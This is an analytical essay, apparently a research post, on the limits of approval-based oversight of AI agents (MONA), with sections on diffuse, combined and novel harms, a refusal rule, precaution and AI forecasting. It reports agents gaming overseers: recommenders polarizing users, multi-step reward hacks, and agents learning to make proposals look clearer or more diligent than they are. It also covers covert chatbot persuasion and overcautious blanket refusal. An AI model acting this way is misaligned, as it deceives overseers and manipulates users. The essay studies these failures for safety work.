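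She still has to know the size of the loss. In this example the action breaks even when each person loses 0.000005. An overseer who accepts Parfit's argument completely but guesses 0.000004 will approve the action. Small effects are also hard to measure directly, so she may have to infer them from larger ones, such as the effects on people with much higher exposure.

### Small influences that fade

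It would be a mistake to conclude that small effects always build up. Whether they do depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose an action adds a small amount $\delta$ to some quantity every period, and a fraction $d$ of whatever has built up disappears in the same time. The total then levels off at

$$S=\frac{\delta}{d}$$

If half of an effect fades every week, a steady weekly influence never adds up to more than two weeks' worth. Freon stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so roughly 1% of it disappears each year and steady emissions build up toward a hundred years' worth. The difference is due to persistence, which the European Environment Agency listed as a warning sign.

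In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a small, repeated influence on people's opinions builds up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

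Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. At least for this policy over these eight weeks, an overseer would have been wrong to fear that hidden nudges would add up to more than an open argument. The covert effect may have been small because the influence faded between conversations or because the subject came up too rarely.

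The researchers conclude that experiments assigning people to persuasive chatbot conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations. In one British study of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments.

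The result is evidence about whether effects accumulate in one person over time, but it doesn't settle what happens when a small effect reaches many people. If the 1-point shift is real, it would change a million minds in an electorate of 100 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 13,600 people per group, and few overseers could run such a test before rating a chatbot's reply. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would need only about 120 per group.

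### When the harm changes what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, can influence their users for years. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulated a news recommender trained with ordinary RL. The recommender learned to polarize its simulated users with early recommendations, because polarized users were easier to please later.

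Short-sighted training removes a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions. In their 2021 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA, with approval and no reward from the environment. But a recommender that doesn't try to change its users may still change them. If an angrier post suits the user's current taste slightly better, an overseer who rates posts by how well they fit that taste will approve it, and the user may come to prefer slightly angrier posts.

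This harm is diffuse and perhaps slow, and it is also unclear whose judgment of it counts. Suppose the overseer correctly foresees that in five years the user will prefer angry posts and be glad to get them. That change may be a loss by the user's present values but not by their future ones, and a better forecast would not settle which values should count.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences, then penalized shifts outside a set the designer had defined as safe. In simulation, this avoided manipulative behavior while keeping users engaged. The method gives the overseer the forecast she lacked, but it still relies on someone to decide which shifts are safe.

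### A society that drifts

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a diffuse harm on a much larger scale. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error can't show Bob whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Christiano feared that AI would widen the gap between society's ability to reach easily measured goals and its ability to reach other goals. Companies would increase reported satisfaction and police forces would reduce reported crime, while people gradually lost the ability to pursue what those measures were meant to represent.

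Approval-based training weakens part of this mechanism, because it doesn't reward an agent for changing a measured result. But the gap can return through the overseer's ratings. An overseer who can see a graph of reported crime but can't see unreported crime will probably approve of actions she expects to improve the graph. Each approval may be reasonable by itself, since reported crime is usually some evidence of actual crime.

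*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, but also because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. That dependence shrinks as AI takes over those roles. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, somewhat as governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. The effects also reinforce each other, because companies with more economic power can influence laws and culture, which might otherwise have counteracted the loss of human control.

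An agent might propose to handle invoices that a clerk used to check. The work would become cheaper and more accurate, and the clerk would move to another department. Any contribution to humanity's loss of influence would be far too small for the overseer to see, much like one refrigerator's share of the ozone hole, so she would have good reason to rate the proposal highly.

She might do so even if she had read Kulveit and colleagues and agreed with them. If her company refuses and its competitors don't, it loses business and the drift continues almost unchanged. Parfit's second argument implies that her approval may still be wrong, because it belongs to a set of approvals that together do harm. But she has no way to get others to refuse as well, and better forecasts wouldn't give her one.

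The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is much harder to test than the chemistry of ozone. One reply is that people with capable and honest AI advisers would notice the drift and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because the drift would weaken voting, but nobody knows whether that would happen faster than people could react. The small effect of covert persuasion is mildly reassuring about one way AI could change a culture. It is little evidence about the economic route, where effects may last longer because a company that has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its software around agents can't easily reverse the decision.

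### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequence

Sometimes each step passes review and the harm comes from combining them. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees after removing names and addresses. The records still contained birth dates, sexes and postal codes. The Cambridge voter roll, which anyone could buy, listed the same details with names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched the two and found the governor's medical records.

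An agent might publish data for a government while an overseer rates each release. If it publishes hospital records without names and then a voter roll without medical information, she can check each one honestly and competently and approve both. To prevent harm, she would have to foresee, when rating the voter roll, that someone could combine it with the hospital records to identify patients.

Heath describes strategies that are "individually innocuous but jointly produce unintended outcomes" as an especially acute form of reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues similarly define a multi-step reward hack as one in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high return but individually insufficient. MONA gives an agent no reason to take the first step in order to profit from the second. But if each step earns approval on its own, the agent will still learn to take both, and will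 cause the harm without planning it.

An overseer can reduce this problem by reviewing the agent's earlier actions whenever she rates a new one. MONA permits this, since it excludes only what happens after that action. But the work grows quickly with the number of actions. A hundred releases contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and she doesn't know in advance which matter. A rule based on how such harms work would help more than checking every group. For example, she could refuse any release that includes full birth dates.

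The size of a step matters too. If the agent had proposed its whole publication program as a single step, the two files would have appeared together. But a step that large is hard to evaluate, and an overseer reading a 300-page program could still miss the match between them.

### What more effort would find

The overseer already has most of what she needs to foresee combined harms and many diffuse ones. She can keep a history, multiply a small loss by the number of people it reaches, and ask how long each effect lasts. This takes time, which an overseer rating thousands of actions a day may not have, but it requires no new knowledge. Similar effort can reveal slow harms when someone knows the mechanism. If only an engineer in another building knows it, the overseer can ask them, and the European Environment Agency recommends better communication for such cases.

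Novel harms depend on how far away the missing knowledge is. The agency's case studies include very different distances.

| Decision | What people had at the time | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Giving antibiotics to British livestock after the 1960s | An expert committee's warning about resistant bacteria | Willingness to act on it |
| Controlling mad cow disease after 1986 | An open question about whether cows pass it to their calves | An experiment, which began in 1989 and found that they do |
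| Choosing CFCs in 1930 | Separate facts about chlorine and ozone | Four decades of atmospheric science |

In the antibiotics case, the committee foresaw the harm, but later decision-makers diluted its conclusions because they considered only what was precisely known. An overseer could make the same mistake however much information she had. In the case of mad cow disease, the British government kept citing the absence of evidence at a time when, as the agency puts it, "no evidence was actually being sought". A more careful overseer would have noticed that nobody had looked, and her best response to the agent's proposal would have been to ask for an experiment before rating it.

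It is hard to name an experiment that would have been enough to predict that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. An overseer who spent a year studying the refrigerant in 1930 could have learned that it would persist and spread, and that it contained chlorine, which was known to destroy ozone. But she would have had no account of how air rises into the stratosphere, and chemists didn't develop methods for following individual fast reactions until the 1950s.

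## Refusing actions whose consequences cannot be foreseen

An overseer who can't foresee a harm can sometimes still notice that she can't describe part of what an action will do, and refuse it for that reason. In 1930, for example, she could have blocked Freon without knowing any atmospheric science by refusing every gas unless she could describe what would happen to it after a leak. If she notices such gaps reliably, approval can block harms she can't foresee.

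### What the rule asks of an overseer

Under the *refusal rule*, the overseer rates an action below a familiar default, such as reordering from the usual supplier, unless she can explain how the action will bring its benefit and what else it will do. MONA already comes close to requiring an explanation of the benefit. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right most often, the overseer approves of an action only insofar as she can see why it helps. The refusal rule adds a condition about everything else the action might do:

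$$r^{A}(a)=\begin{cases}\sum_{f} b(f\mid a)\,V(f) & \text{if } u(a)\le \bar{u}\\[4pt] r^{A}(a_0)-c & \text{if } u(a)>\bar{u}\end{cases}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the probability she gives to important consequences that she can't describe, and $\bar{u}$ is the most she will tolerate. The default action is $a_0$, and $c$ is any positive number. If she tolerates 1% and thinks there is a 5% chance that an unfamiliar coating will have important consequences she can't describe, she refuses the order, however low the price. In the earlier choice between actions X and Y, she weighed her worry against the gain, but under this rule no gain can justify an action that exceeds her limit.

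The rule has a forerunner in international law. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, quoted by Sunstein (2003) in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested a version for training AI. Raters would mark down any leap in an agent's reasoning that they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps to the same conclusion if each step made sense.

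### Undoing an action or making it smaller

Developers can also forbid actions that nobody can undo. This is a different test, because it ignores how well the overseer understands the action.

| | She can describe the consequences | She can't describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Moving a delivery to next week | Changing delivery routes because of a calculation she can't follow |
| Hard to undo | Scrapping an old machine | Putting bolts with an unfamiliar coating into customers' machines |

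The refusal rule blocks the right-hand column, while a ban on irreversible actions blocks the bottom row.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss such limits as a separate precaution. For example, an agent that manages a data center's workload might be free to do anything within a safe range, and an agent that uses a computer might be unable to delete a file completely. They consider such limits sensible where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given result. In the real world there are usually many ways, so an agent that can't delete a file could still overwrite it with blanks.

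Irreversibility is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. One approach in environmental economics is to consider how much flexibility an action gives up. But being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If the supplier accepts returns for 30 days, the company can undo an order for the wrong size of bolt, but not an order for bolts that corrode after two years.

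Smaller steps are easier to understand. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink steps only until they can evaluate each one accurately. Most environments have a natural step size, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. The refusal rule then applies to any step that remains unclear.

But a step can also be too small for the overseer to interpret. A single click reveals little about what the agent is trying to do. Shah recommended that the overseer rate such small actions together, perhaps a hundred at a time.

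### Actions that seem well understood

The overseer no longer has to foresee the harm, but the rule works only if she notices when she doesn't fully understand an action, and this is hardest when the action is routine. She estimates the probability $u(a)$ herself, and if she has never heard of zinc corrosion, she will set $u(a)$ near zero for an ordinary order of bolts. Freon probably seemed well understood too, after passing so many tests.

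An overseer can rely less on her feeling of understanding by writing down answers to a fixed list of questions, such as where the material will end up, who will be exposed to it, and what condition it will be in after twenty years. A blank answer might have revealed what people didn't know about Freon. The list helps only if it contains the right question, but "where does it end up?" is much easier to think of than the chemistry of ozone.

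Training can also make the rule less effective. If the overseer refuses whatever puzzles her, the agent gets more reward by proposing actions that seem clear, whether or not they are. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist antibiotics, and warn against using a weak antibiotic when a resistant infection would be unacceptable. They are discussing ordinary RL, but an agent trained with MONA could still learn to make a single proposal look simpler than it is. The overseer's sense that she understands a proposal would then become less useful as training continued.

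### When doing nothing is risky too

Refusing an action also has consequences, and the overseer may be no better at foreseeing them. This is Sunstein's main objection to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should avoid steps that might cause harm until someone shows they are safe.

The principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A statement by scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In a short version of the argument for the Cato Institute, Sunstein notes that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. The refusal rule resembles the strong version because it rejects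 the agent's action unless the overseer can account for it.

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids them all. People think it gives them guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than about familiar ones that are statistically larger. They also tend to overlook the side effects of the precaution. An overseer could easily make the same mistake by demanding to know how a new supplier's coating will age without ever asking this about the bolts she has bought for years.

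The objection applies directly to training. An overseer who can't describe the long-term consequences of any option must, to be consistent, refuse them all. The agent learns nothing from this, just as it would learn nothing from a general anxiety about agents. The formula avoids this problem only by exempting the default.

She therefore needs a good reason for the exemption. A company that has used and inspected the same bolts outdoors for thirty years has evidence about any harm that appears within that time, which is a much better reason than familiarity. If the default is known to be dangerous, as the older refrigerants were, refusing the alternative lets the known harm continue.

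### What waiting is worth

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) accepts extra caution when a loss would be permanent, arguing that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of such a loss should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

This reasoning goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it. Development is permanent, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. If the government will learn more in the meantime, preservation has an extra value that a comparison of only today's expected costs and benefits would miss. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty,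 irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes redesigning a machine around a new bolt. The overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the bolt's coating is sound. With a sound coating, the redesign is worth $300,000 if the company starts now and $250,000 if it starts a year later. If the coating fails, a recall costs $1,000,000. A corrosion test takes a year, and we assume for now that it is always accurate.

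| Decision | Coating is sound (80%) | Coating fails (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign now | $300,000 | −$1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Wait a year without testing, then redesign | $250,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Wait a year, redesign only if the bolt passes the test | $250,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Redesigning immediately looks worthwhile, but waiting for the test is worth five times as much. The advantage comes entirely from what the company learns from the test, since a year's delay without one is worth nothing.

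Suppose the test detects a bad coating only with probability $q$, though it still never rejects a good one. Waiting is worth $200,000 × $q$, which is better than redesigning now only if $q$ is above 20%. For a novel harm, $q$ may be close to zero because nobody knows what to test for. For example, people would probably have learned nothing about ozone by delaying Freon for a year.

The value of waiting also depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A laboratory test of the bolts meets this condition. If only outdoor use can reveal the fault, the company learns nothing by waiting and would do better to try the bolts in a few of its own machines. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects this reasoning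 with the case for delaying an irreversible business investment when waiting will resolve the uncertainty about its returns.

An overseer therefore has a much better case for postponing an action than for refusing it permanently. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precaution as accepting a loss to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. If she refuses an action and nobody investigates it, she accepts that loss every year and gets little in return.

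### Good moves that nobody understands

Even when the rule works as intended, it blocks good actions along with bad ones. The standard example is AlphaGo's Move 37, a brilliant move that an overseer following the refusal rule would have rejected. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* quotes expert players who said of the program's style that if they had made the same moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists".

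Go is a favorable case for trusting a move that nobody understands, because the rules define winning perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be flawed, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that led to an unfamiliar situation where the reward was wrong. They don't think people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to.

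An overseer who can't tell which proposals are harmful can still decide whether to approve them by weighing the possible gains and losses. Suppose that of ten proposals she can't follow, nine would gain 10 each and one would lose 1,000. Approving all ten would lose 910, so she should refuse them. If the bad one would lose only 20, approving all ten would gain 70, and refusing them would be a mistake.

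Christiano has described a harder case, in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseers can approve the design and judge the AI by whether it works, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a wide range of what the AI could do for them. Christiano hoped to avoid this choice by having a second AI system criticize the proposal until a person could judge it.

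If a Go program understands one move better than its overseer and she refuses it because she can't foresee its consequences, the program plays slightly worse. An AI physicist might be useful mainly because it understands things that people don't, so the same rule would block much of its most useful work.

### An auditor without the context

Byrnes expects the rule to block far more than brilliant moves. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he considers an AI designing an airplane that proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question might be excellent, but to know that, the auditor would have to understand the state of the design, aerospace engineering, and metallurgy. She sees only one step of a project the AI has worked on from the start.

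The auditor has to be able to tell which email would advance the project, not just confirm that an email is reasonable. The AI in Byrnes's example cares only about how its next step will look to her, not whether the airplane ever flies. If a million similar emails would look equally reasonable to her and only one would advance the project, training gives the AI no reason to send that one. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor ran it herself, unless each audit takes almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

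The refusal rule doesn't help with the emails, because if the overseer refuses every email whose purpose she can't explain, she also refuses the useful one. Like the foresight ceiling, this limit comes from what she can distinguish.

Byrnes sees a related problem when the AI needs information. Suppose it is designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure or already knows the answer and is asking because the request looks diligent. She can check whether she would be unsure herself, but the AI has context she lacks, and less experience and time. Training therefore favors questions that look helpful to an AI, which may not be the ones this AI needs answered.

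An overseer can approve a $225 purchase without understanding why the agent needs it, since the worst likely outcome is a wasted $225. If she applied the refusal rule here, she might block information that would have helped the agent explain its later steps. She has good reason to relax the rule when an action can't do much damage.

Byrnes thinks the total loss of capability could be so great that an advanced AI trained this way couldn't do anything significant. He allows that the AI systems of 2023, when he made the argument, might have lost no capability or even gained some. He also worries that his objections have good answers he didn't find.

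### How the MONA researchers reply

Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging a plan is easier than making one. They agree that an overseer would be too restrictive if she approved only steps she could build on to finish the task herself. They say she should instead assume that the agent will continue the task, and estimate how useful the step will be to it. In the airplane example, she would only have to know whether an agent that can design airplanes is likely to need the tempering temperature, not how to use it herself.

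This reduces the problem of context but doesn't remove it. An overseer who can read the agent's earlier steps gets some of the context Byrnes says she lacks, but not what the agent learned along the way and never put into words.

The agent can also explain itself before the overseer rates its action. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that finds new strategies and tells people why they would work. The refusal rule would then apply only to actions that remain unclear after the explanation. An explanation might have won approval for Move 37, but only if it convinced Go players before they saw the rest of the game. The researchers acknowledge that explanations can also mislead.

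In the discussion under the post, the researchers add some evidence that an agent can improve beyond what its overseer's ratings directly reward. In the test-writing and loan experiments, the MONA agents got better at the real task even though the ratings covered only part of it. This counts against the most severe reading of Byrnes's argument. But the researchers note that some of the feedback came from actual checks, such as whether a program passed its tests. The tasks also took only two steps, so the overseer had hardly any context to miss.

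Finally, Farquhar and colleagues reply that they never meant the trade for every system. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on current agents, because the possible damage was limited and better monitoring would be enough. They had in mind systems with strongly superhuman abilities, whose mistakes people might be unable to detect or repair. They also saw a use for it wherever even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable. For such systems, they think giving up some brilliant strategies is probably worthwhile. Developers might not accept that trade, and Ngo doubts that agents trained this way could compete with agents trained on results.

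### When refusal adds safety

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would cause a harm that the overseer doesn't foresee. She refuses 98 of the 980 harmless ones because they puzzle her, and in each case the agent falls back on a safe default. The gain in safety depends on how many of the 20 harmful ones also puzzle her.

| How her puzzlement relates to the harm | Harmful actions she refuses | Harmful share of the actions she approves |
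|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions puzzle her more often | 14 of 20 | 0.7% |
| Harmful and harmless actions puzzle her equally often | 2 of 20 | 2.0% |
| Harmful actions puzzle her less often | 1 of 20 | 2.1% |

In the first case, the rule removes most of the harm and a tenth of the useful work, although she foresaw none of that harm. In the second, it removes a tenth of both, which she could have achieved by running the agent 10% less. In the third, the rule does worse than simply running the agent less.

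The first case is most likely when a novel harm has visible signs of novelty, such as a new material, a program written in an unusual way or a price that nobody can explain. The second is likely when the harm comes from a familiar action. A manager who lets an agent check invoices in place of a clerk understands the proposal, and so does an official who publishes a voter roll. The third could arise after long training, once the agent has learned which proposals its overseer finds easy to follow.

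## How much foresight AI help adds

An overseer who rejects every action she doesn't understand will reject some good ones. She would reject fewer good actions if she could better foresee their effects, and an AI system might help by forecasting what an action will do, pointing out its flaws or arguing against it. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, but there is much less evidence that they can forecast an action's effects, which is what approval depends on.

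### Forecasting an effect

Suppose the head of purchasing asks an AI how likely a recall is if the company orders the cheap bolts. The answer could be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the bolts. Perhaps the company buys cheap parts only when it is short of money, and at such times it also skips inspections. To rate the order, she needs to know how much difference the order itself makes:

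$$\text{effect}=P(Y\mid \text{do}(a))-P(Y\mid \text{do}(a_0))$$

Here $Y$ is the recall, $a$ is the order and $a_0$ is the alternative, such as buying from the usual supplier. The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that someone simply chooses $a$, so the forecaster shouldn't treat the choice as evidence about other circumstances.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how a forecast can mislead when it is read as the effect of a decision. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States legislated a pause in training frontier models before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. Its forecasts were 62% and 8%, which seem to mean that a pause would make such damage almost eight times as likely. But its reasoning was that such a law, to which it gave only a 1.5% chance, would probably pass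 only after some great shock, and the shock would cause the damage. An overseer who used these numbers in her ratings would mark down a precaution because it tends to be taken when something has already gone wrong.

Forecasts of effects are also harder to score. The usual measure for a forecast of an event is the *Brier score*, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the company orders the cheap bolts, nobody will see what would have happened with the others, so that half of the forecast can't be scored. Researchers can get around this with randomized experiments or a simulated world they can run twice.

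### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts, mostly about events one to five years away. He found that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and that everyone's accuracy fell as the events got further off. In a smaller part of the project, he asked about events up to 25 years away. After the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored those forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

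In 1988 and 1997, the forecasters had estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997, they had also estimated where borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and have known causes. They compared the forecasts with a formula that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

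| Average Brier score | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People can have some foresight over 25 years. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance to changes that happened within that time and 9% to those that didn't. For border changes, the specialists gave 37% and 14%, and their expertise was no advantage. The samples were small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country.

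The forecasting scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock and colleagues had told people to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the forecasts were zero. The rounding hardly affects a Brier score, but it would ruin an approval rating. In the earlier example, the overseer had to give action X at least a 0.4% chance of causing a large harm to block it, and this scale would round 0.4% to zero.

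The other detail concerns how risk builds up. If a bolt has a 10% chance of failing in its first five years, and the risk stays the same, its chance of failing within 25 years is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5\approx 41\%$$

Most people who put the five-year risk at 10% or more put the long-term risk too low according to this formula. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. An AI assistant could easily correct this mistake, since doing so takes only arithmetic.

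### AI forecasters catch up

The best-known comparison of human and AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human benchmark is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that the models would catch up in November.

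By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on the other questions, which come from data series such as share prices.

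The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are about weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI, but its point about data seems fair.

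Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the adjustment by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using the score

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, meaning the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. The bots' score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it then reached −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. If the bots gave the outcome 50%, a gap of that size would mean the professionals gave it 50.13%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

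Bots have done well in open competition too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in one Metaculus tournament in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

These results all concern the near future. The spring questions from Metaculus were about events within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticizes the short horizons. An AI system can probably give an overseer excellent advice about whether a delivery will be late, but these results provide little evidence about whether it can predict what the bolts will look like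 in ten years.

### Can AI systems predict what an action will do?

AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do as well on questions about effects. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. They were working on a better test.

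*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight, to score forecasts of effects. The researchers had computer players play each game to turn 60, then stopped it and gave AI models a written report on it. The models forecast what would be true 30 to 210 turns later. Because a game can be saved, the researchers could also copy it, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play on to see what difference the change made.

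On ordinary questions about these games, the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored better at the longest range. The models had read the reports correctly, so the errors came from forecasting.

To test forecasts of effects, Lee and colleagues tried two changes, making a civilization a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models forecast better, on average, when told about the change. But the researchers describe this part of the work as a demonstration. The models were also older, such as GPT-5.1, and the computer players follow fixed rules, unlike suppliers and customers, who adapt.

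Randomized experiments can test AI predictions about real people because they measure effects directly. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, and the result held for unpublished experiments the model couldn't have seen. This is encouraging, since GPT-4 is old and the effects were causal. But a survey experiment records what people say minutes after reading something, and an overseer mostly needs to know about effects that take longer.

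FutureSearch tries to get forecasts of effects by telling the model to imagine that it is in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The company thinks this works when a specific person supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. An overseer rating an agent's order would often meet these conditions. FutureSearch has checked its forecaster's record on ordinary questions, but it reports no test of how accurate these decision forecasts are.

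There is even less evidence about how well agents predict the consequences of their own actions in a real company. A developer could collect some cheaply by having the purchasing agent forecast the results of two similar offers, picking one of the offers at random, and checking hundreds of these forecasts against what happened. This would work for late deliveries, but corrosion would take years to show up.

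### When more capable models forecast worse

More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models of varying ability forecast quantities by giving a range, including a high value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. More capable models gave better ranges at 30 turns in Freeciv but worse ones at 210 turns, with the correlation between ability and accuracy falling from 0.67 to −0.42.

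To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. More capable models forecast these worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When growth before the fall was linear, the more capable models did better again. Apparently, they were quicker to recognize exponential growth and too confident that it would continue. More capable models also did worse on real data for COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not for influenza, which grows less explosively.

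Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases, especially with COVID-19, but not with hyperinflation. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a currency reform as something that could stabilize them, but it gave that possibility almost no weight. Its forecasts followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. An overseer can likewise recognize a possible harm and give it almost no weight.

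This error can make an overseer too cautious or too lax, depending on what is growing. An exaggerated forecast would lead her to refuse too many proposals that might start a growing harm, and to approve too readily those that promise growing profits, because it doesn't account for the growth stopping. A model's published record might not show this weakness. Most forecasting tests score only whether a quantity will pass some threshold, and Merrill and colleagues found that the weakness disappears when they score the same forecasts that way.

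### People with an AI adviser

An accurate AI forecaster helps an overseer only if she uses it well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, gave 991 people forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some got GPT-4 Turbo told to forecast like a superforecaster. Others got GPT-4 Turbo told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, and a control group got a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

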